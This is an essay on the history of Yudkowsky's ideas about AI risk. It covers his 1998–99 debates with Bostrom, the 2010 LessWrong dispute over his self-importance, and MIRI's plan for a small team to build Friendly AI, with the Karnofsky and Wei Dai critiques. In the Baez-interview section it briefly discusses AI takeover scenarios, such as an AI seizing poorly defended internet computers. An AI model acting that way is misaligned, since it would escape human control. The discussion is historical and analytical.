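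Yudkowsky had two objections, both quoted by Bostrom. One was that the programmers might get the AI's values wrong. If they defined "human" too rigidly, he said, people might spend billions of years screaming, forbidden to change themselves or even to relieve their boredom. This is a recognisable AI safety argument, in which a machine does exactly what its makers wrote down and produces something they would hate. In 1998 he used it as a reason not to write any values down. Bostrom thought the risk was slim and suggested safeguards, such as letting a democratic vote by humans or their descendants override the other rules. He bet that Yudkowsky could think of "some good safety-measures" if he put his mind to it.

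Yudkowsky's other objection was moral. Bostrom had said that people would want to make sure the machines were kind to them. Yudkowsky answered that ensuring this would be as immoral as torturing children to death. Bostrom replied that even if it were slightly immoral, people should still do it, "simply because we want to survive".

A few weeks later, in January 1999, list member J. R. Molloy wrote that a sane AI would threaten humanity more than an insane one, because human culture was insane. Yudkowsky replied that if it was really that bad, "I'm going to side with the AIs." He added that humans had probably got a few things right.

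In February, Bostrom refuted the argument about the meaning of life, nine years before Yudkowsky did so in public. Bostrom wrote on the 25th that if we know nothing about objective values, then for all we know the search for them has a "horribly negative utility". In the notation above, V might be an enormous negative number, and Yudkowsky had assumed without evidence that it was positive. Bostrom also argued that what a person should rationally do depends on her current preferences, so someone who doesn't want to find the objective values, or to build a machine that will, has no reason to start.

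The same day, Yudkowsky answered that the dispute about objective morality didn't matter, because he could write an AI with no initial goals. He thought superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems, since goals were an accident of the way human minds are built. Two days later, Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour is simply "smart, purposeful action". He gave the example of a shrewd military commander who feels nothing but still has to know what he is trying to achieve.

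Early in March, Bostrom tried again with an imaginary on-screen robot called RatioBot. One of its two components is a list that assigns a numerical value to each possible state of its universe. He added that with human-level AIs "we need to be on our guard against unexpected consequences". Yudkowsky replied that the human mind doesn't work like RatioBot, and that any goals programmers put into an AI would turn out to be wrong and be replaced "no matter what we do to prevent it".

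Later that month a member signing as den Otter told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating nanotechnology and "underestimating the threat of Powers". Yudkowsky had just given humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, with nanotechnological war likely before 2015 and a self-improving AI not until about 2020. Given those estimates, he didn't think anyone was in a position to be choosy about which superintelligence arrived. Den Otter would accept only a Singularity in which he personally became superintelligent, and he proposed waiting for it on Mars. He was right that Yudkowsky had ranked the two dangers in the wrong order, but unlike Bostrom, he didn't suggest a way to make an AI safe.

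### Testing "the null string"

In "A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky says that he worked out the dangers from "the null string", a programmer's term for an empty input. He might mean that nobody had to persuade him or that he had no sources.

The records support Yudkowsky if he means that nobody persuaded him to change his mind. Bostrom argued with him for three months without success, and Gilliam's objection in 2002 had no effect at the time. In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky attributes both his doubt in 2000 and his realisation in 2002 to his own thinking, and nothing in the archived messages contradicts that. Giving up a cherished theory without being forced to is fairly unusual.

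The claim is false if he means that he had no sources. By his own account, he already had a reply in 1997 to people who said a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, so he had encountered the idea. Bostrom then gave him the central problem of Friendly AI and a rough outline of a solution at least a year before his first doubt.

The resemblances are close. Yudkowsky remembers thinking in 2000 that people might prefer not to die even if nothing is right or wrong. Bostrom had told him in 1998 that people should protect themselves whatever morality required, because they wanted to survive. In 2002 Yudkowsky realised that an AI steers towards whatever outcomes its utility function scores highly, and RatioBot's list of states and numbers is a utility function. This doesn't prove that he got the ideas from Bostrom. People do reject an argument and later think of it themselves, with or without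 a buried memory of it, and probably no one can now tell which happened here. His comparison of minds with natural selection and a fictional device also has no counterpart in these messages. But the four posts about the change don't mention Bostrom, and someone who read only those posts would think that Yudkowsky came to the problem on his own.

Few readers could have corrected that impression, because the archive's settings blocked search engines. Its messages did not appear in Google until a commenter on *AI Risk Opportunity*, a 2012 history of early ideas about the subject, set up a searchable copy. Another commenter there doubted that it was worth establishing who had which idea first, since it would not help people decide what to do next. That may be true of most such questions, but the history is more useful when someone cites how he came to his ideas as a reason to trust his judgement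 of other researchers.

The history by Muehlhauser (2012), who was then running the institute, includes a much earlier version of the problem. In 1959, twenty years before Yudkowsky was born, I. J. Good wrote that self-improving machines might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". Yudkowsky was therefore not the first to see the problem, but Good's passage has no bearing on whether he found it independently unless he had read it by 2000. He was also not alone once he had taken up the problem. In 2001, the year of *Creating Friendly AI*, Bostrom finished the first version of a paper on threats to human survival. In its abstract, Bostrom (2002) names machine intelligence next to nanotechnology as a source of unprecedented risks.

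Ben Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, thought that Yudkowsky still hadn't made his case in writing by 2010. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), Goertzel criticized what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. He said that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the idea. He had to construct one himself, and promised to revise his essay if anyone sent him a link to a better one. He accepted that AGI carried risks, possibly even to human survival. Goertzel had an interest in his own AGI project, but he had read the material, and if he couldn't find the argument there, outsiders could hardly have been expected to reconstruct it. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts don't supply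 the argument either, because in them he explains how he came to believe in the danger and mostly assumes that he was right.

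## The 2010 dispute over his importance

By 2010 readers of LessWrong were arguing openly about how important Yudkowsky thought he was. The argument grew out of an answer he gave in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a video of him answering readers' questions that he filmed on 11 December 2009. One reader asked what would happen to research on Friendly AI if he disappeared in a "freak meteorite accident". Yudkowsky answered that Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, would take over responsibility for getting the planet through safely, and that Marcello Herreshoff, a collaborator, would be responsible for spotting a second Yudkowsky if one turned up. He said he didn't currently know of anyone else who could do his work. This is a claim to unique ability, though he limited it to the people he knew of at the time and made it in answer to a reader's question.

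In August 2010 a graduate student in mathematics, writing on LessWrong as multifoliaterose, quoted the answer in *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. He said he knew clever people who had heard Yudkowsky make such claims, disbelieved them, and become less willing to think about threats to human survival. He allowed that the claims might be true but said readers had no way to check them. He concluded that Yudkowsky had increased the danger to humanity by making them, and that a donation to the institute would probably do more harm than good.

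A commenter called JRMayne went further and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be calling himself "the most important person in human history". Yudkowsky had not said this. JRMayne inferred it from two beliefs he attributed to Yudkowsky, that Friendly AI was the most important project ever and that Yudkowsky was most likely to complete it. Another reader later pointed out a gap in this inference. Several projects might each be necessary to save the world, and each might have one person who knew more or tried harder than anyone else. All of those people could truthfully say what Yudkowsky said about the meteorite, but at most one of them could be the most important person in history.

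Multifoliaterose asked Yudkowsky to disown the conclusion if JRMayne had misunderstood him. Yudkowsky did not disown it, and Multifoliaterose soon published a second post, *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010).

### The principle and Yudkowsky's reply

The critic argued that the modern world is too complicated for anyone, however talented, to have good reason to believe himself the most important person in history without "doing something which very visibly and decisively alters the fate of humanity". He added that anyone who believed this of himself in 2010 was suffering from "extreme delusions of grandeur". In high school, he himself had believed that God had sent him to save the human race. He thought that people fit new information into whatever story flatters them most, and that the only protection is to take pride in doubting oneself.

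The critic unwisely took Yudkowsky's silence as confirmation. One reader asked whether Barack Obama also had to deny being a Muslim every time someone said he was. A donor and former visiting fellow of the institute, writing as Airedale, pointed the critic to "The Level Above Mine", a post in which Yudkowsky had expressed doubts about his own abilities. The critic added a note saying that this "significantly lowers" his confidence that Yudkowsky held the belief, though he still wanted a plain denial.

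Yudkowsky answered in the comments. He didn't discuss his opinion of himself and attacked the principle instead. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If nobody can have good reason to hold this belief, then the world must be such that the evidence never leads a reasonable person to it.
2. That is a conclusion about the world, and the critic had reached it by noticing which thoughts reminded him of his own teenage delusions.
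3. Take a specific problem, "reflective decision theory", meaning a theory of rational choice that an AI could apply to decisions about changing itself. Suppose people can know that this problem is critical to Friendly AI, and only a few people at the institute are working on it. Those few would then have good reason to hold the forbidden belief.
4. By the principle, then, nobody can know that reflective decision theory is critical.
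5. But the only way to find out whether it is critical is to think about Friendly AI. Facts about a researcher's psychology can't settle it.
6. So the principle is false.

The third step is the weak one. A handful of people can be the only ones working on a critical problem without any of them being the most important person in history. That would also require that nobody would take their place, that they could solve the problem, and that one of them would make most of the difference. Yudkowsky's argument depends on something close to the claim that he was irreplaceable, but he went on to defend the claim that nobody else was working on the problem.

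He made that claim in the same comment. He wrote that the world was in "a ridiculous state of practically nobody working on" problems such as this one. He agreed that it was ridiculous, "but seriously, blame the world, not me". The word "practically" leaves room for exceptions, and he used "we" when he described the work, so he was making the claim for a small group, not just for himself. He was also blaming others for neglecting the problem, which would make little sense if he thought only he could solve it. Taken by itself, the remark suggests that he thought others could be doing the work.

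The thread supports him on the narrow point. A commenter who was working on Friendly AI himself named only Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and one other person when he discussed whose efforts might bring progress. Bill Hibbard and Nick Bostrom had also been thinking about dangerous AI, but neither man's earlier work amounts to a theory of how an AI should reason about rewriting itself. Yudkowsky's explanation for the neglect is harder to accept. He said the world failed on much simpler issues, such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics and signing up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, which few people do. Only someone who already agrees with him on both issues will count these as failures. One reader of the critic's earlier post guessed in a comment that most people who posted on LessWrong hadn't signed up for cryonics either.

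### A ban or a low starting probability

A commenter called khafra thought Yudkowsky had refuted a principle that the critic's argument didn't need. The critic could have meant the argument as an appeal to a reference class, a group of similar cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out the same way. Here the group is people who believe they are among the most important in the world but have not yet done anything visible to show it. Nearly all of them have been wrong, which doesn't prove the next one is wrong but is a reason to start from a low probability that they are right. The critic agreed with khafra and told Yudkowsky that his reply distorted the post.

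To illustrate this version with invented numbers, suppose that one in ten thousand people who have held the belief without a visible achievement was right. A new claimant then starts with a one in ten thousand chance of being right. If the facts about AI, meaning the danger and the lack of people working on it, are a hundred times more likely if he is right than if he is wrong, his chance rises to about 1%. If they are a hundred thousand times more likely, it rises to about 91%. Khafra called it "an open question" whether the evidence about AI was strong enough to overcome the group's poor record.

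This version survives Yudkowsky's argument because it rules nothing out in advance. It is also a normal way to reason. A bank manager may doubt a customer's proof that he will soon be rich before she finds the mistake in it, because she has heard many such proofs. But the critic did write that nobody "can have good reason" for the belief, which rules it out in advance, so Yudkowsky refuted, or came close to refuting, what the post actually said. The repaired version can't settle the matter either. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that if the critic had only named a group and put Yudkowsky in it, there was little left to do except read what Yudkowsky had written about Friendly AI. That seems right, because once the critic has fixed a starting probability, everything depends on evidence about AI, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to argue about.

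The commenter who was working on Friendly AI made a similar point more carefully by breaking the dispute into nine statements. Several are premises about the world: it is in danger, Friendly AI is possible, Friendly AI would help, and most people's work does not. Only one premise is about the person, that his work contributes to Friendly AI. If all the others are true, even a small contribution makes his work more important than most people's, so a critic who rejects that conclusion has to say which premise is false. If the false premise is about the world, the person's character is irrelevant. The commenter did think that Yudkowsky overrated his own technical ability, though by less than the post implied.

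Others objected that the premise about the person applies to more people than it seems to. They argued that any successful project would use results from mathematicians and philosophers who had never heard of Friendly AI, and that these people would also have contributed. JRMayne complained that the list left out the beliefs that bothered him, such as the belief that nobody else could do the work.

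The critic accepted almost all of the analysis. He conceded that people working on Friendly AI could credibly think their work had a higher expected value than that of 99.99% of the population, "maybe higher". The world had about seven billion people at the time, so the remaining 0.01% was about 700,000 people. He was willing to count Yudkowsky among them, and denied only that Yudkowsky could credibly rank himself first among everyone who had ever lived.

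### Whether someone else would have done it

In another reply, a commenter pointed to the gap in Yudkowsky's third step. Even if he was right about nearly everything, the commenter wrote, it would not follow that nobody else would think about these problems if a car killed him tomorrow. The commenter credited the point to Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to the institute. On this view, if the problems are necessary, people will probably take them up when they become more urgent.

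This argument doesn't contradict the sole-effort claim. Yudkowsky could be right that practically nobody was working on reflective decision theory in 2010, and Shulman could be right that plenty of people would work on it later. But the argument weakens the inference from sole effort to irreplaceability, so it helps the critic more than the reference class does. Its weakness is timing. If a solution takes ten years to find and there are only five years of warning before AGI, people who start when the problem becomes urgent will finish five years too late. Yudkowsky could have replied along these lines, but in his comment on the principle he didn't address how long the work would take or how much warning there would be.

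Many more people took up AI safety as AI systems became more capable, which fits Shulman's forecast. That growth is an imperfect test of the forecast, because some of them had read Yudkowsky first.

One commenter thought the critics had misread Yudkowsky and that he didn't believe he was irreplaceable, "exactly". On this reading, Yudkowsky thought any sufficiently intelligent AI not built to be Friendly would threaten human survival, and the only practical defence was to build a Friendly one first. The institute didn't have to build it, and he didn't have to be the most important person on the team. If his early death doomed the world, it would be because nobody else had tried, not because nobody else could have. Of the five kinds of claim, this reading rules out unique ability but not irreplaceability.

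The reading fits "blame the world, not me" very well. It fits the meteorite answer less well, because Yudkowsky said there that he didn't know of anyone else who *could* take over, and it doesn't fit his autobiographical page of 2000 at all. Airedale explained the meteorite answer by arguing that few people had the ability, but that the bigger obstacle was finding someone who also had the equally rare wish to spend a lifetime on the problem. Otherwise it would have been odd for Yudkowsky to name Vassar, whose strengths were in spreading awareness of the risks, not in designing a Friendly AI.

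The commenter who offered the milder reading also gave some evidence against it. He recalled that Yudkowsky had once bet Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing, that he could solve all of Earth's emergency problems before de Grey cured ageing. Yudkowsky may have been joking about the bet, but he was serious about what other people had failed to try.

### One in a billion

Another commenter, Unknowns, tried to specify which beliefs were unreasonable. He wrote that nobody could be highly confident of all three of these at once: that he himself is critical to a Friendly AI project with a significant chance of success, that Friendly AI has no significant chance without that project, and that the world is doomed without Friendly AI. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. Unknowns thought somebody could be about 70% confident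 in the combination without being crazy, but not much more. His own estimates were at most 20% each for the first and third beliefs and about 90% for the second. These multiply to 3.6%, but he set his limit at 5% because the three are not fully independent.

Yudkowsky replied, "I certainly do not assign a probability as high as 70%" to the combination. This was his clearest disclaimer in the thread, but he was denying that level of confidence, not the claim itself. He gave no figure of his own, and 60% would be consistent with what he wrote. He said his real objection was to forbidding a conclusion on psychological grounds and then using the ban to draw inferences about the facts.

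The critic then put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in his Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion, and perhaps much less. Yudkowsky said he wished the laws of argument allowed him to declare that the critic had blown himself up. Another reader found it ironic that the critic was so confident when he had just accused Yudkowsky of overconfidence.

A commenter answered with a rough calculation:

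- a 10% chance that AGI is easy enough for the world to build within a few decades;
- a 1% chance, if so, that a team of supergeniuses could build the Friendly kind first;
- an independent 10% chance that Yudkowsky manages to assemble such a team.

Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand, and the commenter thought the inputs were conservative. He added that the critic didn't have to believe the calculation for it to matter. If the critic gave his own estimate 90% of his confidence and the rival estimate 10%, the combined probability would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in a hundred thousand. That is ten thousand times the critic's figure, and almost all of it comes from the estimate he considers unlikely. To keep the total below two in a billion, he could give the rival estimate a weight of at most about one in a hundred thousand.

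Yudkowsky's supporters might assume that his playing a critical role would decide whether everyone lived or died. On that assumption, counting only the seven billion people alive at the time, if he had a one-in-a-billion chance of playing that role, his work would save seven lives in expectation. At one in a hundred thousand it would save 70,000, and at one in ten thousand it would save 700,000. A donor who accepted the critic's number could reasonably give to almost any good medical charity instead.

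The critic was not persuaded. He thought that someone could use similar remarks to justify nearly anything, and promised a fuller explanation later. His objection was fair as applied to the three inputs, which nobody had measured. Anyone can write down a few modest-looking percentages and leave out obstacles they haven't thought of. But the argument about mixing estimates only requires that those inputs not be almost certainly wrong. One way to reach one in a billion is to suppose three independent obstacles, each of which Yudkowsky has a one-in-a-thousand chance of overcoming. As a later commenter pointed out, all three obstacles would have to be virtually certain to exist, not just plausible, because otherwise the possibilities without them would account for most of the total probability.

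The commenter with the nine statements added that if one researcher of Yudkowsky's ability has less than one chance in a billion of succeeding, success would seem to require a billion such researchers. He put that ability at about one person in ten thousand, so the world would need about a thousand times its actual population to supply them. The critic replied that chances don't add up in this way. Another commenter explained why with the example of moving a couch downstairs, which one man has almost no chance of doing alone but can probably do with a friend. Similarly, a community of a hundred thousand such researchers can do things that no member has even a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of doing alone. The critic agreed, and said he thought the institute should work with existing institutions and not attempt Friendly AI by itself. His low estimate was mostly a judgement about small teams,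 and would have caused less offence if he had presented it that way.

None of these estimates supports a boast, because even the one that favours Yudkowsky puts his chance of playing the critical role at only 0.01%.

### What he would and would not deny

Yudkowsky did disclaim several things in the thread. One reader said that people badly wanted to hear him admit that he was being ambitious and might fail. "Success is not assured," Yudkowsky answered, though he wasn't sure what confessing to ambition would mean. He also said that smarter people than himself existed. He had asked Herreshoff whether he had ever met anyone with more raw intellectual power than Yudkowsky, and wasn't surprised when Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway. Yudkowsky thought it might take a search beyond a few dozen clever people to find someone more brilliant and better educated in mathematics who would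 make him obsolete, but he wrote as though such a person might come. This was a much weaker position than the one he had taken in 2000.

Yudkowsky's other denial was a reply to a commenter who had used the word "protagonist" for the hypothetical person whose beliefs they were discussing. He wrote, "I also disclaim that I do not believe myself to be the protagonist." Taken literally, this means that he does believe it. Readers discussed the grammar at some length, and one suggested that by "disclaim" he meant "add the following disclaimer". This must be correct, because he went on to explain that "the world is not a story, and does not have a plot". This explanation makes the denial less useful to his critics than it looks, because somebody could still matter more than everyone else in a world with no plot and therefore no protagonist.

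He never gave the plain denial that the critic had asked for twice. He said his policy was to think about Friendly AI itself and not worry about "how important or unimportant that makes me", partly because an argument about his importance was "a sure loss once the argument starts". The missing denial is poor evidence either way, since a person might answer like this because he had an enormous opinion of himself or because he found the question useless. When a commenter suggested that the fate of the universe might depend on saving him from megalomania, he noticed "a certain humor" in the idea that being deluded about his importance was terrible because it might lead him to destroy the world.

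The critic had said that he would gladly fund the institute if it became as open about its plans and as welcoming to criticism as the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute in 2012. On 24 February 2014 the critic added notes to the top of both posts. He wrote that *The Importance of Self-Doubt* had "unnecessary negative connotations", despite his efforts to avoid them, and that he would now frame it differently. He wrote that he had based *Existential Risk and Public Relations* on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute, and that his concerns had been legitimate but less significant than he had thought. In both notes he said that the institute had changed substantially since 2010 and that his criticisms no longer applied to it. Critics rarely volunteer such corrections, and these deserve weight as a judgement of the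 institute. He didn't withdraw the principle, and he didn't say whether Yudkowsky's opinion of himself had changed.

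## The plan for one small team to build Friendly AI

By 2011 the Singularity Institute planned for a small team of researchers to solve the theory of Friendly AI. That team, or one very like it, would then use the theory to build the first superintelligence before anybody else built an unsafe one. Yudkowsky described the plan in a video that went online that year, saying that as a research fellow he was supposed to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". He summed up the reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A reader later transcribed these remarks in the discussion of Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), which looks back critically at the plan.

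Yudkowsky was volunteering for a job, not saying that nobody else could do it. In the same video he said the institute was also trying to get other people to work on the problem. But anyone who expected the plan to succeed had to assume a lot about the team.

### What the team had to be able to do

Yudkowsky explained his reasoning at length in an interview with the mathematician John Baez, published in 2011. Baez mentioned in the LessWrong discussion *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* that they had talked the previous autumn, a few months after the dispute over Yudkowsky's importance.

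Yudkowsky guessed that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement would take "all the marbles". One possible threshold was being smart enough to take over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. If he was right, a safe AI that arrived a year after an unsafe one would be useless. He also didn't think anyone could stop people from trying to develop AI, so the cautious developers had to finish first.

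Yudkowsky also said they were racing people who were "trying to solve a fundamentally easier wrong problem". An incautious developer only has to make a machine powerful, while a cautious one also has to give it the right goals and make sure it keeps them through perhaps a billion rewrites of its own code.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI would usually want to keep its goals. His example was Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. But Yudkowsky couldn't prove this, partly because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

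Suppose an AI is about to replace itself with a new version that acts on whatever it can prove. To trust the new version, the AI needs to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same system of proof, the AI must prove, for every statement P, that "if this system proves P, then P is true". According to Löb's theorem, a system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove that sentence only when it can already prove P. For example, a system that could prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent and therefore useless. A consistent system therefore can't prove, for every P, that its proof of P would make P true. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to design a self-modifying AI that wouldn't examine itself, decide it couldn't trust its own proofs and delete the system that produced them.

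Some invented numbers illustrate this handicap. Suppose an unsafe AGI takes 10,000 years of researchers' work, and making it safe takes another 5,000. A thousand researchers elsewhere will finish the unsafe one in ten years. A team of ten can put in only 100 years of work in that time, so to complete the 15,000 years needed for a safe AGI, each member has to be 150 times as productive as a rival researcher.

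Nobody could reasonably expect that of a team, but the calculation assumes that research speeds up in proportion to the number of people doing it. If the problem depends on a few insights, a thousand confused people may take longer than ten who understand it. Yudkowsky leaned towards this view. He told Baez that 95% of the difficulty in his subject would be in working out which theorem was worth proving. He also said that one breakthrough might make the whole problem look fairly easy or reveal another twenty years of work.

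The plan also depended on how good the competition was. Yudkowsky said that the people he had met who expected their AI projects to bring them eternal fame were "not top-notch minds", and contrasted them with leading mainstream researchers such as Peter Norvig. He thought better scientists might be more careful once self-improving AI became a serious prospect, or might make the same mistake. He aimed to persuade the most capable people to join a cautious project or stay out of the field. This was sensible, but the team could lose its advantage if a few strong groups ignored him. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in the year of the interview.

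Yudkowsky said he knew practically no advanced mathematics by the standards of a real mathematician, and that he had watched Marcello Herreshoff prove in thirty seconds something he had failed to prove in an hour. He did claim good taste in results. He would sometimes look at the end of one of Herreshoff's derivations and say it was wrong, and about half the time it was. He planned to write a book on rationality, study mathematics for at least a year, then finish the theory, build the AI and run it, "at which point, if all goes well, we Win".

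Yudkowsky also said in the interview that "practically no one" was working on Friendly AI, and that his abilities "seem applicable to it". This is much weaker than his sentence from 2000 about being the only one who could make the effort, since "seem applicable" would describe the abilities of thousands of people.

Carl Shulman gave a different reason for keeping the team small. In a comment from about 2011, he wrote that one of the main purposes was to have "a team that can actually stop" and abandon a design it could not show to be safe. On this view, members have to be more willing than other people to throw away years of their own work, but not more brilliant. A donor would have had to take this restraint largely on trust, because it is hard to demonstrate in advance.

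### The "arrogance problem"

Luke Muehlhauser knew that outsiders found such trust difficult. While running the institute, he addressed the subject on LessWrong in *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*. He cited *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction, as an accomplishment that would help counter the accusation of arrogance. One commenter imagined delighting people at a party by telling a stranger that the story's author also worked on AI. Another pointed out that this works only if the stranger has read the story, whereas papers in mainstream journals raise a person's standing even among people who have not read them.

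The second commenter was right about what an outsider needs, because most people deciding whether to trust a small team with the future won't read the few hundred pages of Yudkowsky that would let them form an opinion of his mind. Even an enthusiastic reader of the novel learns little from it about whether he can solve a problem in mathematical logic.

LessWrong readers also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had actually claimed. One wrote that Yudkowsky frequently presented himself as having the intellect to transform the world in "impossible" ways. He recalled a long series of exchanges in which Yudkowsky, when asked to show some code, said that writing an AI wasn't so hard for someone with the right qualifications but would be immoral before the philosophy was ready. Another reader said that Yudkowsky had never said this, and that it would badly damage his credibility if he had. The first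 reader became less sure of his memory and didn't know whether he would bother to check.

Nobody could find the worst boast mentioned in the discussion, and the quotations that readers did produce were milder. One was the answer about the meteorite, which a third reader called a "megalomaniacal slip", though not an arrogant one, because anybody who disliked the video could click away. Another came from Yudkowsky's document on what a Friendly AI should aim at, where he wrote, on behalf of the organisation, that "only the Singularity Institute has even tried to address" one issue.

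### Karnofsky's assessment

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell gave the plan its most careful outside review. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He thought reducing threats to human survival was a promising cause, but that the institute's arguments were wrong or badly made, and that acting on them would probably increase the danger.

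His first objection would apply to any team. He imagined that the institute had designed its AI, had a formal argument that it was Friendly, and had shown the argument to a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the AI on. He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that this one amounted to "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

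Karnofsky also thought an AGI would be safer as a tool than as an agent. A tool, such as Google Maps, works out the best answer and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent carries out the answer itself. He believed programmers could probably build an AGI as a tool and ask it for help with Friendly AI, and that its help might make all the earlier theory unnecessary. He had heard the reply that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power, but he doubted that a programmer reckless enough to do that would slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness.

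Karnofsky also saw no specific evidence that the institute's staff were suited to the task they had set themselves. He thought they had too little basis for believing they were more rational than other people, and that an organisation with such important arguments should have attracted more impressive endorsements. The last two objections reinforce each other, because a small group that can't point to outside experts who have checked its work has to rely on its own judgement.

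Yudkowsky had told Baez that academics gain prestige by working on famous problems alongside other prestigious people, so they tend to avoid important problems that are frightening and confusing. If so, few experts would have endorsed the institute even if it was right, and the lack of endorsements is weak evidence against its ideas. But every neglected researcher can offer the same explanation, including those who deserve the neglect. The explanation weakens Karnofsky's objection without giving donors a positive reason for confidence.

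After reading a draft, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken in ways that the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky counted this concession in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser still defended the institute as an important target for donors in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, where he also described Karnofsky as intelligent and capable of changing his mind about big questions.

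Yudkowsky replied separately and rejected the idea that an AGI could safely be a passive tool. Even if he was right, his reply would not answer the first objection, since tools might be dangerous and Friendly AI might still be too hard for any team to build.

### How Wei Dai remembers the argument

Karnofsky's critique included a passage from Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography. Dai feared that someone would prove a design safe, but that the proof, or the definition of "safe" behind it, would turn out to be wrong. He said this still happened often in cryptography after decades of practice, and proving an AI Friendly looked harder.

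In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai returned to what he called the most central of his old debates with Yudkowsky. He argued that the institute's plan of about 2013 had been a bad one even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy, and that people could have seen this at the time. He gave five reasons:

- The team was relying on its own controversial theory of what morality is.
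- A small group could easily miss a hidden problem, so it could never be confident enough to justify switching the AI on.
- Success would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world.
- Most of the world would not have trusted them with that decision if it had known about it.
- The plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to be heard.

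The second reason is the most damaging to the idea of a specially careful team. Dai argued that such a team would either be too cautious to launch its AI, which would make the plan pointless, or launch it anyway, which would be reckless. A commenter who had worked for years on a later version of the plan replied that the team could try to solve the problem and build nothing unless it succeeded. He thought experts could sometimes know that a system was secure in a certain sense, even though many amateurs wrongly believe this about their own systems. Dai wanted scrutiny by thousands of first-rate researchers over years or decades, as with public cryptography standards, but thought the institute's need for speed and secrecy ruled that out.

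Dai said he had started arguing against the plan in 2004, and quoted his suggestion from that year that the institute might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and exploring other routes, such as making people more intelligent. Later he proposed increasing the number of geniuses through cloning or embryo selection, and trying to delay AI until they had grown up. He recalled that the institute and its supporters defended their plan against his objections, so the objections never became accepted wisdom on LessWrong. He also suspected that Yudkowsky's "insistence and optimism" about building Friendly AI had discouraged work on increasing human intelligence, but said he had no direct evidence.

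Another commenter, who estimated that he was a quarter devil's advocate, thought Dai was blaming the plan for an effect of Yudkowsky's publicity. Yudkowsky had told everybody that superintelligence was important and dangerous, which could have attracted DeepMind's founders even if he had never tried to build Friendly AI. The commenter guessed that the founders expected the institute to fail to build anything powerful and didn't see it as a competitor. He also noted that in 2004 Dai himself had recommended publicising the danger. He thought the other four objections would apply to anybody who built a superintelligence, so Dai needed to show that some alternative was better.

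This is a good reply to Dai's fifth reason, and it also affects how much credit or blame Yudkowsky deserves. According to an article Dai cited, Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. If those events mattered, he influenced AI development by talking to people, and his small team's theory had little to do with it.

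### What people wrote at the time

Dai first described the plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and remembered their strategy as making technical progress, building a public field of research, and improving the judgement of people who would make important decisions about AGI. Dai changed the phrase to "world-altering". He thought Habryka had arrived too late to see the earlier plan, and that Yudkowsky had been more eager than his colleagues to help build the AI himself.

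The documents mostly support what Dai says about Yudkowsky. In the 2011 video, Yudkowsky says that the institute's mission is to build a Friendly AI and that its staff will build it. In 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that when Yudkowsky discussed who would build the first such system, he usually meant MIRI itself or "a functional equivalent", which allows for someone else to build it if they are sufficiently like MIRI.

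Habryka's memory describes the organisation better than it describes Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that as an intern he had spent more than a hundred hours working with everyone there to write its first strategic plan. The 2011 plan's three main strategies were solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, attracting people and money, and running the institute better. None was to build an AI. When he and Yudkowsky revised the bylaws in early 2013, they compromised on a mission that included building one only "as necessary", which Muehlhauser hoped it would never be.

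Yudkowsky made a similar allowance that October in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a discussion with Karnofsky and others. He said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it", though not necessarily in MIRI's basement. But he had little hope of taking a set of results to some random AGI project thirty years later and persuading its staff to use them. He expected that a project that already took the danger seriously would build the AI, and he wanted MIRI to gather researchers more than people with influence. On this view, another group could replace MIRI, but only if its members thought much as he did.

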